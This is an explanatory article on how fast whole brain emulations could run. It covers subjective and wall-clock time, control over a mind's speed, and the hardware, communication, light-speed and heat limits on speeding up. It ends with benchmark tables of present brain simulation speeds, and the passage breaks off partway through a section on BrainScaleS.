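# Speeding Up and Slowing Down Emulated Minds

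## What does it mean to change the speed of an emulated mind?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to build a computer model that thinks and behaves as that brain does. Popular writers call this "uploading". In *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes what a society of such minds might look like, the economist Robin Hanson calls each one an "em". An emulated mind's speed would be adjustable, unlike a living brain's, because a computer can run the same program quickly or slowly and an operator can stop and restart it.

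### What an emulation is, and how far off

"Emulation" is stricter than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, reserve it for a model that copies the brain's internal causal dynamics as well as its outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, keep that distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it would contain whatever in the brain had stored it.

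*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) describes one way to create an emulated mind. Technicians preserve a brain in a glass-like state, slice it thinly and image the slices under microscopes, possibly destroying the original. Software assembles the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the synapses (the junctions between them), then combines the map with a library of neuroscience that specifies how each type of component behaves. A powerful computer runs the resulting emulation, which could inhabit a virtual world or control a robot body. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that this could be done without a theory of intelligence, and that it would be enough to know the low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next.

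Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution of single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons in it, out of about 16,000 cells. Teams have run networks of roughly human size on supercomputers, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons, not copies of anyone's brain. Even the emulation of a fruit fly is unfinished. In September 2026, videos circulated of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber, driven by the wiring diagram of a real fly's nervous system. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies": most such demonstrations never complete the loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly was overtrained on one track and made little use of its eyes.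 The wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

Two surveys published in 2025 give some idea of when specialists expect this to change. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference attendees contacted replied. The human date is also coarse, because respondents chose from a list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150.

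In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025) asked 67 experts when there would be a computer system of any design with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Emulations account for little of that probability. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle (a median of 88%, against 70% for machine-learning systems), but gave them only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, against 50% for machine learning. Some cited the limits of scanning and hardware, and large projects that missed their goals, such as Europe's Human Brain Project. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

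The neuroscientists' 2125 is a better guide to when emulation might arrive than "50% by 2050", which is not a forecast about emulation. Even so, 2125 may be too late, since some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected AI to make emulation arrive sooner, and neither survey reflects AI progress after March 2025.

### Run rate, and what it is not

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference". The run rate, k, measures this difference as the number of seconds of brain activity the computer emulates in one second of ordinary time. At k = 1, the emulation runs at the same speed as a living brain.

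Two clocks are then in play. Wall-clock time is what a clock outside the emulation measures. Subjective time is what the emulated brain's own activity measures, and at a steady speed

subjective time = k × wall-clock time.

A pause is the case k = 0. The computer stops, saves the emulation's state, and can later resume from the same point. The pause adds nothing to subjective time, however long it lasts.

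| Run rate (k) | One wall-clock second holds | One hour holds | One day holds | One year holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pause) | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 1/1,000 | 1 millisecond | 3.6 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 1 | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 42 days | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 2,700 years | 1 million years |

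Hanson expects emulations to run at a wide range of speeds, depending on their jobs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes some living out a lifetime while others begin a single thought. His prediction is based on economics, and whether any machine could reach the speeds in the bottom rows of the table is a separate engineering question.

The run rate differs from the processor's clock rate, which is measured in gigahertz. Suppose the program advances the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. If the computer also takes a tenth of a millisecond to calculate each step, k is 1; if it takes a full millisecond, k is 0.1. A faster clock helps only to the extent that the processor was busy calculating rather than waiting for data. Waiting matters a great deal for brains of mammalian size, because the main hardware bottlenecks, as Zanichelli and colleagues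 report, are memory capacity and the links between chips. They estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs around 10^14 operations per second, which one top graphics chip can manage. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has 288 gigabytes. An operator could also halve k without changing the clock rate, by leaving the processor idle between steps or having two minds take turns on it. Hanson's ems change speed by moving to different hardware.

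Changing the run rate also has nothing to do with relativity. A space traveller moving at close to the speed of light ages less than people at home because time passes more slowly aboard the ship, for its clocks and the traveller's cells alike. The processor running an emulation at k = 1/1,000 can sit in the same room as an ordinary clock and age at the ordinary rate, but it does less of the emulation's work per second. Relativity also has no counterpart to the fast end of the table, because no journey makes a traveller age a thousand times as much as the people who stayed home.

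Drugs and danger are a more tempting comparison. A minute can feel much longer than a minute, as Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, observes, and people who have been in car crashes often describe the seconds before impact as drawn out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat such cases as distorted perception of time and not as a change in its subjective rate. Even in a brain on cocaine, they argue, the basic neural computations probably run at about their usual speed. The drug makes the brain flit faster from thought to thought, so that it gives less subjective time to each. A higher run rate speeds up everything, down to the individual synapse, and the person need not feel rushed at all. (Whether the extra subjective time matters morally is a further and disputed question.)

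### Why an emulation cannot feel its own speed

Suppose an operator slows down an emulated brain together with its virtual surroundings. The person inside would notice nothing, and the reason is visible in the mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulated system as a state x that changes by a fixed rule f under the influence of inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)).

Here t counts steps of the computation, not seconds of real time. If the inputs come from a virtual world that the same computer updates in the same way, brain and world together form a single state with a single update rule. Suppose we run this combined system twice from the same state, once at k = 1 and once at k = 1/1,000. The first step gives the same result in both runs, because the starting state and the rule are the same, and the rule does not depend on how long the computer takes over each step. The second step therefore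 starts from identical states and also gives the same result, as does every later step.

Everything the person could use as evidence of their speed is in the emulation's sequence of states, which is the same at any speed. Their virtual pulse, the virtual clock on the wall and their own counting of seconds all slow down by the same factor. If the thought "today is dragging" occurs at step nine billion of the slow run, it also occurs at step nine billion of the normal run, so it can't be evidence that the run is slow. Likewise, if the emulation is paused for a century in the middle of the person's sentence, they finish the sentence without noticing the gap.

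Holden Karnofsky makes an argument with the same structure about material rather than speed in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*. If someone replaced his neurons one by one with electronic parts that sent exactly the same signals, he could not notice his experience dimming, because noticing would change his behavior, and by stipulation his behavior stays the same.

The argument is a logical one and holds only under certain conditions. The rule must not depend on an outside clock. The operator must not gain speed through shortcuts such as longer steps or cruder neurons, because these change f and may therefore change the mind. If the program adds random noise, as a model of a noisy brain might, two runs will diverge, but they would also diverge at equal speeds, so the divergence carries no information about k. The system must also be sealed, because a single live video feed, phone call or dated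 email from outside is enough to reveal the rate.

### A fast brain with slow input

Most emulations with work to do would not be sealed, so the mismatch would be obvious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload running at k = 1,000 and watching through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. The upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. It would have time for this because a fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, which is nearly seven subjective minutes at that speed.

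Speech fares worse. At k = 2, a colleague's voice would sound like a recording played at half speed, an octave too low. At k = 1,000, a four-second sentence would seem to last over an hour. It would also be inaudible, because even the highest pitch humans can hear, about 20,000 vibrations a second, would drop to 20, the lowest they can hear. An ordinary camera taking 30 pictures a second would deliver a new one every 33 subjective seconds. For a slow mind, outside events would seem faster. At k = 1/1,000, an hour-long visit would seem to last under four seconds, and the sun would cross the sky in less than a minute.

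One remedy is to match the sensors and the body to the brain. A camera taking 30,000 pictures a second would give the upload smooth vision again, though hardly anything it saw would seem to move. Bodies are harder to match, because limbs swing at a natural rate. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the movable parts of a human body swing with periods of a fraction of a second, and that human reaction times are similar. Smaller bodies swing faster, so they suit faster brains. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that the natural body for a "kilo-em", an em at k = 1,000, would be about a millimetre tall, and that gravity would seem weak to it and the wind strong.

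The other remedy is virtual surroundings that run at the same k, so that mugs fall and people talk at what seems the normal pace. Karnofsky suggests that a plain virtual office with a working virtual computer would be enough for most remote work. Email would spare a fast em from listening to slow speech, but not from waiting for replies. At k = 1,000, a reply that takes someone at ordinary speed an hour to write arrives six weeks later for the em. Hanson infers that ems who talk often would benefit from running at similar speeds. Distance would matter as well, because people can converse comfortably in a virtual room only if signals cross between them faster than they can react. If ems have a reaction time of a tenth of a second at normal speed, they react in a tenth of a millisecond at k = 1,000, and light travels 30 kilometres in that time.

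### Who might hold the control

At least four parties might control an emulated mind's speed. The emulated person might set it, running fast before a deadline and slow through a dull decade. The hardware's owner could set it against anyone's wishes, since the program runs only when the machine runs it. An employer who pays for the computing would have its own reasons to want more subjective hours before Friday, or none over the weekend. A state could cap the speed or order a pause. Hanson's ems also worry about thieves, who could copy a mind and run it as they pleased.

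Cold Takes sketches how these powers might be divided. In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, a private company owns the server, but digital people have full legal rights and long prepaid contracts to keep running. The company may not significantly change their virtual environment without their consent, and it must stop running anyone who asks it to. The scenario describes running at different speeds as something digital people can do rather than something done to them. Once a person's contract expires, though, the company may switch them off. In his dystopian scenario, the only rule is that whoever owns the server may run whatever they like on it.

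The four do not have equal power. A person, an employer or a state without its own machines has to act through a contract or a law, while the owner of the hardware can act directly. An owner who also controls the virtual surroundings can act in secret, and could pause someone for a year and set every virtual calendar to hide the gap. The only protection would be a source of the date that the owner could not tamper with.

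## Can an emulation be sped up as easily as it can be slowed down?

Slowing an emulation down is easier than speeding it up. An operator can slow any digital emulation as much as they like by making the computer wait, but speeding one up requires a machine that finishes each step sooner. Arithmetic, communication, distance and heat all limit the possible speedup.

### Slowing down

An operator can make k as low as they like by idling the processor for longer between steps or sharing it among more minds. A long pause requires only storage for the mind's state. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts that state at three to five petabytes for a human brain, most of it describing synapses. Ordinary disks can hold that much data, though it would take many of them.

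Accepting a low speed also lets a small machine run a large brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 experiment in which Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion simple neurons on just 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days, so k was below one four-millionth. Izhikevich saved memory by having the program regenerate the connections whenever it needed them. A program emulating a particular person would have to fetch the connections from storage, because no formula can reproduce them.

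Suppose a single computer stores an emulated brain as four petabytes on disk and must read all of it, at 10 gigabytes a second, for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. Each step takes 4.6 days, and one second of the person's life takes about 127 years. The program can run this slowly, but the practical limit is how long someone keeps the machine in repair.

Special-purpose digital chips can slow down too. SpiNNaker, a Manchester machine built from many small, low-power processors, was designed to run neural networks at k = 1. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to simulate the same patch of cortex, the roughly 100,000 neurons and one billion synapses under a square millimetre of brain surface. SpiNNaker first ran this simulation 20 times slower than its designed speed because the team's way of assigning neurons to processors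 overloaded the hardware. A year later, better software brought it up to k = 1.

### Hardware and bodies that cannot slow down

Analogue neuromorphic chips are an exception. In a digital simulation, a program updates a number that represents a neuron's voltage. In BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg, a capacitor holds an actual voltage, which rises and falls at a rate set by the circuit, with no program to delay. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports a speed 10,000 times that of biology, and *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports 1,000 times for the second generation.

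These chips can't run at an ordinary pace because large currents charge their small capacitors quickly. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS engineers chose large currents to make the circuits more precise, but with such small capacitors the circuits could not reach the long time constants needed to interact with the world in real time. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) notes that users of the first-generation system can adjust the speed through the neuron settings, though 10,000 is typical. Some adjustment around that figure still leaves the system far from k = 1, let alone k = 1/1,000. Pausing would also be awkward. An analogue circuit has no gap between steps, so an operator would have to record every voltage at the same instant and later restore them all.

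An emulated mind with a physical body faces a different problem, because slowing its computer doesn't slow the world around it. A robot that trips hits the floor in under a second. At k = 1/1,000, the mind controlling it would have less than a subjective millisecond to put a foot out. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than brains if computing power is scarce, and they note that this would limit real-time contact with the physical world. They also consider connecting an emulation to a biological body through its nerves, which would still work at their normal speed.

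A fast mind needs a body and surroundings that keep pace with it. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks on the second-generation chip in which both the agent and its environment ran several orders of magnitude faster than their biological counterparts.

### Hanson's argument for a million-fold speed-up

Hanson makes the case for very fast emulations in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs. The fastest electronic circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, more than 10 billion times faster. What matters, then, is how many of these circuit cycles a computer needs to work out when one neuron will fire. Suppose it needs 10,000. Then

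10,000 × 1.5 trillionths of a second = 15 billionths of a second,

and 20 milliseconds divided by 15 billionths of a second is about 1.3 million. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles is a reasonable allowance, because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. He concludes that speed-ups of at least a million seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

The argument extrapolates from the speed of components. Nobody has built a machine like this, and several assumptions have to hold at once.

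The first is that 10,000 cycles are enough. Sandberg and Bostrom list how much arithmetic various neuron models require, which gives a way to check. The simplest common model, integrate-and-fire, adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. It needs about five operations per millisecond of brain time, or 100 for Hanson's 20 milliseconds. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs 24,000 for the same period. Both figures ignore the neuron's branches. Modeling those means dividing the cell into many compartments, which multiplies the work by 1,000 to 10,000 and brings the Hodgkin-Huxley total to between 24 million and 240 million operations. The simplest model therefore fits within Hanson's allowance, but a model with that many compartments fits only if thousands of arithmetic units work on each neuron at the same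 time. Nobody knows yet which kind of model an emulation would need.

Hanson also treats the time a circuit takes to switch as the length of a computing cycle. In a working processor, a signal passes through a chain of switches in each cycle, and commercial chips run at only a few billion cycles a second. At four billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 2.5 microseconds, and the same calculation gives k = 8,000 instead of 1.3 million, which is still extremely fast.

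Speed also depends on the amount of hardware. The million-fold figure was calculated for one neuron, and a human brain has about 86 billion. It holds for the whole brain only if every neuron has its own circuitry. If each processor had to handle 1,000 neurons in turn, the speed would fall by a factor of 1,000.

Finally, Hanson himself adds a proviso about energy. Senk and colleagues put the energy use of BrainScaleS at 12 billionths of a joule each time a signal crosses a synapse, in a test on a scaled-down network. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If a signal crosses each of them once a second, hardware this efficient would draw 1.2 megawatts at k = 1, compared with a few tens of watts for the brain itself. At k = 1,000,000, it would draw 1.2 million megawatts, roughly a third of the electricity the world generates. This calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that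 a million-fold speed-up depends on much more efficient hardware as well as faster circuits.

### Steps that have to wait their turn

Adding processors helps only with work that they can share. A serial step has to finish before the next can begin, however many processors are standing by. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the consequence. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies it to minds running on computers. If a fraction f of a program's work can be divided among n processors, they finish the job

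1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one processor would.

Suppose a single processor needs 1,000 seconds to emulate one second of brain activity, and only one of those seconds is serial work. The fraction of the work that can run in parallel, f, is then 0.999.

| Processors | Serial work | Shared work | Total for one brain second | Run rate (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 999 s | 1,000 s | 0.001 |
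| 1,000 | 1 s | 0.999 s | 2.0 s | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 s | 0.001 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 1 s | 0 | 1 s | 1 |

The first thousand processors make the emulation 500 times faster, but the next 999,000 only double its speed. No number of processors can raise k above 1. To reach k = 1,000, the programmers would have to cut the serial work to less than a millisecond per second of brain time.

The neurons themselves are not the obstacle to speeding up an emulation, because they all act at once. Sandberg and Bostrom consider brain models naturally suited to parallel computing for this reason. Hanson's figure of 20 milliseconds for a neuron to react is also encouraging. At that speed, a one-second thought can involve a chain of at most about 50 neurons firing one after another, so the brain must do nearly all of its work in parallel.

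Simulators typically advance a network in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and these steps can't run in parallel because each starts from the result of the one before. One brain second therefore takes 10,000 consecutive steps, and any fixed delay in a step occurs 10,000 times. Senk and colleagues give an example from graphics chips. A program has to launch several batches of work on the chip in every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The simulator GeNN needs four launches per step for the cortical patch, which take at least 10 microseconds. This would limit it to about k = 10 even if the arithmetic took no time.

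*How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* draws the much stronger conclusion that brain simulators built from ordinary processors with present technology "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", meaning a brain that learns and develops, and especially not in real time. "Surely" now looks too strong. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. When they quadrupled the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) from 4,608 to 18,432, the simulation ran almost 3.8 times as fast. If serial work had already dominated, the extra nodes would have made little difference. But the synapses in this network never change in strength, so it can't learn, and the paper's conclusion has not yet been fully tested.

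Extra processors can be useful even when they can't make a program faster. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that the serial part of the work often doesn't grow with the problem. A digital mind might use the extra capacity to follow more trains of thought at once. This suits an artificial mind better than an emulation of a particular person, because a person given a vastly larger working memory would no longer have the brain that the engineers copied. The spare processors could instead run additional people.

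### Moving the data

A more serious objection to very fast emulation is that communication between processors, rather than arithmetic, may limit the speed. A neuron sends signals to thousands of others, some of them on the far side of the brain. Spreading the brain over more processors gives each one less arithmetic to do, but it also puts more of each neuron's targets on other processors, so the processors have to exchange more messages.

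Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, measured this. They split the running time of a simulation into two parts:

total time = time spent calculating + time spent communicating.

More processors reduce the first part but not the second, so the simulation always takes at least as long as its communication. Zenke and Gerstner tested this with a network of 4,000 neurons, on a single 16-core machine and across four machines connected by Ethernet. With their own simulator, the network ran slower on four machines than on one. They concluded that it would be hard to get much beyond k = 10 on ordinary computers, and that adding more computers would not help.

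That limit depended on the equipment. In 2023, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips with customised connections ran the much larger cortical patch at k = 20. Senk and colleagues point out that conventional processors would have taken longer than that for communication alone.

Simulating a whole brain creates heavy network traffic. Feng and colleagues call the spreading of signals "fundamentally a communication problem". The average message in their simulation is only 357 bytes long, whereas network links work efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending these messages individually would use only about 4% of a link's capacity, so the team's software bundles messages going the same way and relays them from node to node.

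Feng and colleagues' simulation consists of about 295,000 separate processes, each responsible for a small piece of the brain. The average process sends signals to about 19,000 others, or 6% of the total, and the busiest to about 92,000. These figures don't support the stronger form of the objection that critics sometimes make, that every step needs data from most of the brain.

It also helps that the brain's signals are slow. Signals in this model take an average of 76 steps to arrive, so the computer can deliver most of them in the background while it calculates the steps in between. Zenke and Gerstner varied the delays in their network from 0.2 to 20 milliseconds and also found that they could usefully add more processors when the delays were longer.

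But this trick works only while there is enough calculation to cover the time spent sending messages. Feng and colleagues reached this limit when they ran a simulation of half a brain on more and more nodes. Going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 gave 93% of the ideal gain. At 18,432 nodes, the figure dropped to 71% because calculation no longer covered the communication, so eight times the hardware gave about 5.7 times the speed. Speeding up an emulation leads toward the same limit, because it requires less work per processor and less time per step. The objection therefore explains why the returns diminish, but it does not show that speeding up is impossible.

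Data also has to move within each chip, between memory and processor. According to the 2026 memo, a program that read and updated every synapse at every step would have to move 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) a second to keep up with a living brain. Almost all of those updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it could be 10 to 50 times faster overall. For simple neuron models this needn't reduce accuracy, because the program can calculate exactly what happens to the neuron between signals, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain. But it can't skip ahead for the brain as a whole, because if 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, more than eight million of them fire in every step.

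*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human emulation on current hardware could reach about k = 5. It assumes 20,000 H100-class graphics chips, each holding about 4.3 million neurons and needing 11 microseconds of arithmetic per step. At k = 5, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for communication. At k = 10, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic. More chips would raise this speed limit, because the estimate includes only enough to hold the brain in memory. Doubling the number would roughly halve the time spent on arithmetic. Beyond k = 100, however, each step must finish in less than a microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and return, so extra chips no longer help.

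### The speed of light, and the speed of networks

Faster networks would raise that ceiling, but not indefinitely. Suppose a signal takes a time t to cross the brain. In an emulation running at k, the same signal has to cross the machine in t/k of wall-clock time. It can't travel faster than light, whose speed is c, so the machine's width must be less than

c × t / k.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross the brain, travelling along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so at k = 1 the processors could be in different cities. The table extends this calculation to higher speeds, as an illustration rather than a forecast, and compares the time available with a network delay of one microsecond.

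| Run rate (k) | Time for a signal to cross the machine | Greatest width at the speed of light | Share of that time taken by a one-microsecond network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 millisecond | 300 km | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | all of it |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 30 cm | 1,000 times too slow |

At k = 1,000, the machine can still be the size of a large data centre. At k = 1,000,000, it has to fit in a box 30 centimetres wide, or 15 centimetres, about the width of a human head, if signals travel at half the speed of light, as Hanson says they do on circuit boards. Hanson reaches much the same result by comparing electronic signals with nerve signals. Nerve signals travel at between 0.5 and 120 metres a second, so electronic signals are at least a million times faster. An emulated brain the size of a real one could therefore run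 about a million times faster, and a smaller one could run faster still.

These widths apply to connections that span the whole brain. Neighbouring neurons exchange signals with shorter delays, but engineers can also place them close together in the machine. If a program makes all its processors wait for one another at every 0.1-millisecond step, t falls to 0.1 milliseconds and every width in the table shrinks by a factor of ten, to 3 centimetres at a million-fold speed-up.

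The last column shows how far real networks are from the limit set by light. Feng and colleagues report a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, and Senk and colleagues give 0.5 microseconds for a modern link of another type and 5 for an older one. With a delay of a microsecond, an emulation can't exceed k = 1,000 if its signals have a millisecond to arrive, or k = 100 if all the processors synchronise at every step. The achievable speeds are lower, because these limits leave no time for calculation and many messages need more than one hop. Packing the same equipment more tightly would help little. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so in any machine much smaller than that, most of the delay comes from the electronics.

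Exceeding this ceiling probably means abandoning networks of separate computers. One alternative is hardware like BrainScaleS, whose first version puts 384 chips on a single silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. Each wafer has up to 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses, and runs at k = 10,000. About 2.3 million such wafers would have as many synapses as a human brain. Stacked a centimetre apart, they would fill a cube about 10 metres across, which is within the light-speed limit of 30 metres at that speed.

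Heat might limit the speed-up. At 12 billionths of a joule per signal, the cube would give off 12,000 megawatts, about as much as a dozen large power stations produce. Doubling k doubles the power but halves the greatest permitted width, which leaves a quarter of the surface for removing heat. For a machine as wide as the speed of light allows, the heat per square metre therefore grows in proportion to k³, so it increases a billion-fold from k = 1,000 to k = 1,000,000.

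At a million-fold speed-up, even hardware that matched the lowest estimate of the brain's energy use would give off about two megawatts of heat from a 30-centimetre box. That is roughly the power density of a nuclear reactor's core. Engineers can cool reactors, so this doesn't prove the speed-up is impossible. But by Senk and colleagues' figures, present neuromorphic hardware uses at least 10,000 times as much energy per signal as a brain does, and nobody knows how to cool a box that gives off that much heat.

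### Where the symmetry breaks

In principle, speeding up and slowing down are the same operation, and the speed of a living brain has no special status in physics. In practice, a digital emulation has a maximum speed but no minimum. On networked computers like today's, the maximum is probably nearer 5 times the speed of a living brain than 1,000 times. A million-fold speed-up wouldn't break any known physical law, but it would take a machine the size of a head, made of components that don't exist, and Hanson's count of circuit cycles doesn't show that anyone could build it. On analogue hardware, slowing down is harder than speeding up, because the hardware is naturally fast and its owners can't make it slow.

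An operator can slow down a digital emulation immediately on their existing machine. But once that machine is running at full capacity, they can speed the emulation up only by improving the software or finding a faster machine.

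## How fast do brain simulations run today?

Digital simulations of a small patch of mammalian cortex now run at up to k = 20. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain are much slower, and the fastest with a published speed runs at k = 1/65. Analogue chips reach k = 10,000, but only with small networks.

Neuroscientists usually report a real-time factor, the number of wall-clock seconds a machine needs to simulate one second of brain activity. It is the inverse of the run rate, so a real-time factor of 20 means k = 0.05. A "sub-realtime" simulation has a real-time factor below 1, so it runs faster than a living brain. The table converts the published figures. A point neuron models the cell as a single voltage, with no branches.

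| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine (year) | Real-time factor | Run rate (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical patch, scaled down | Under 77,000 | Up to 43 million | Point, analogue | BrainScaleS, one wafer (2024) | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | 12 computers (2018) | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | SpiNNaker (2018) | 20 | 0.05 |
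| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | One graphics chip (2018) | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | SpiNNaker (2019) | 1 | 1 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | One graphics chip (2021) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | Two computers (2022) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | IBM INC-3000 (2022) | 0.25 | 4 |
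| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | One graphics chip (2023) | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Cortical patch | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | neuroAIx (2023) | 0.05 | 20 |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 15 million connected pairs | Point | Ordinary processor (2025) | 4.4 to 14 | 0.23 to 0.07 |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 15 million connected pairs | Point | 12 Loihi 2 chips (2025) | 0.054 to 5.8 | 19 to 0.17 |
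| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million connected pairs | Point | One reprogrammable chip (2026) | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku (2025) | 32 | 0.03 |
| Human-sized network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics chips (2022) | 65 to 119 | 0.015 to 0.008 |
| Human-sized network | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine (2026) | Not reported | Unknown |

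### The race to simulate a patch of cortex

More than half of these rows describe the same network, the patch of cortex that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann modelled in 2014. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, somewhat fewer than the round numbers Senk and colleagues use for such a patch. Its integrate-and-fire neurons have a voltage that leaks away between signals. In *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020), Golosio and colleagues describe this as one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. The neurons are connected at random, with probabilities that depend on cell type and layer.

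The model became a speed benchmark partly because it has as many synapses per neuron as real cortex. Earlier models had fewer, which made them easier to run but left doubts about whether their activity was realistic. Kurth and colleagues (2021) add in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* that larger brain networks are less densely connected, so they are easier to simulate for their size. Every benchmark run must also reproduce the same firing statistics, which makes it harder to gain speed by sacrificing accuracy.

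In 2014, simulating one second of the model's activity took several minutes. By 2018, it took 2.5 seconds on a cluster of 12 computers and 1.8 seconds on a single graphics chip. In 2021, a graphics chip did it in under one second. Kurth and colleagues then also got below one second with ordinary processors. They reached k = 1.5 on one computer and k = 1.9 on two, so doubling the hardware made the simulation only about a quarter faster.

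The next gains came from reprogrammable chips, whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. A team ran the patch at k = 4 using 345 of the 432 chips in INC-3000, a cluster IBM had built for artificial intelligence research. A year later, a single consumer graphics card nearly matched that speed. neuroAIx, a system with 35 reprogrammable chips, reached k = 20. Its designers gave the neuron updates their own circuits, had the system fetch synapse data from memory before it was needed, and added links between distant chips so that messages made fewer hops.

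Extrapolating from these results, Senk and colleagues think that ordinary processors and graphics chips will struggle to reach k = 10 without much better algorithms, but that k = 100 is plausible for specialised chips with smaller transistors. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *NeuroRing* (2026), which describes another system of reprogrammable chips.

### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

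SpiNNaker's design speed of k = 1 is useful for controlling a robot, but that job requires more than a good average speed. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes et al., 2019) distinguishes "mean" real time, in which a whole run takes no longer than the activity it simulates, from "true" real time, in which every step finishes on schedule. A simulation that fell behind during a burst of activity and caught up afterwards could still achieve mean real time, but the delay could cause a robot it controlled to hit a wall.

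SpiNNaker missed its target in 2018 because its engineers had planned for steps of one millisecond, but the cortical patch needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly. Rhodes and colleagues fixed this mainly by dividing the work of handling incoming signals among more processors. They also changed the model's starting voltages, because many neurons had begun above their firing threshold and all fired in the first step, which overloaded the machine. With these changes, SpiNNaker finished every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds, and the team kept it running for 12 hours.

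BrainScaleS has no such schedule to keep, because its circuits behave like neurons without calculating anything. How fast a circuit's voltage leaks away depends on its time constant:

time constant = capacitance / leak conductance.

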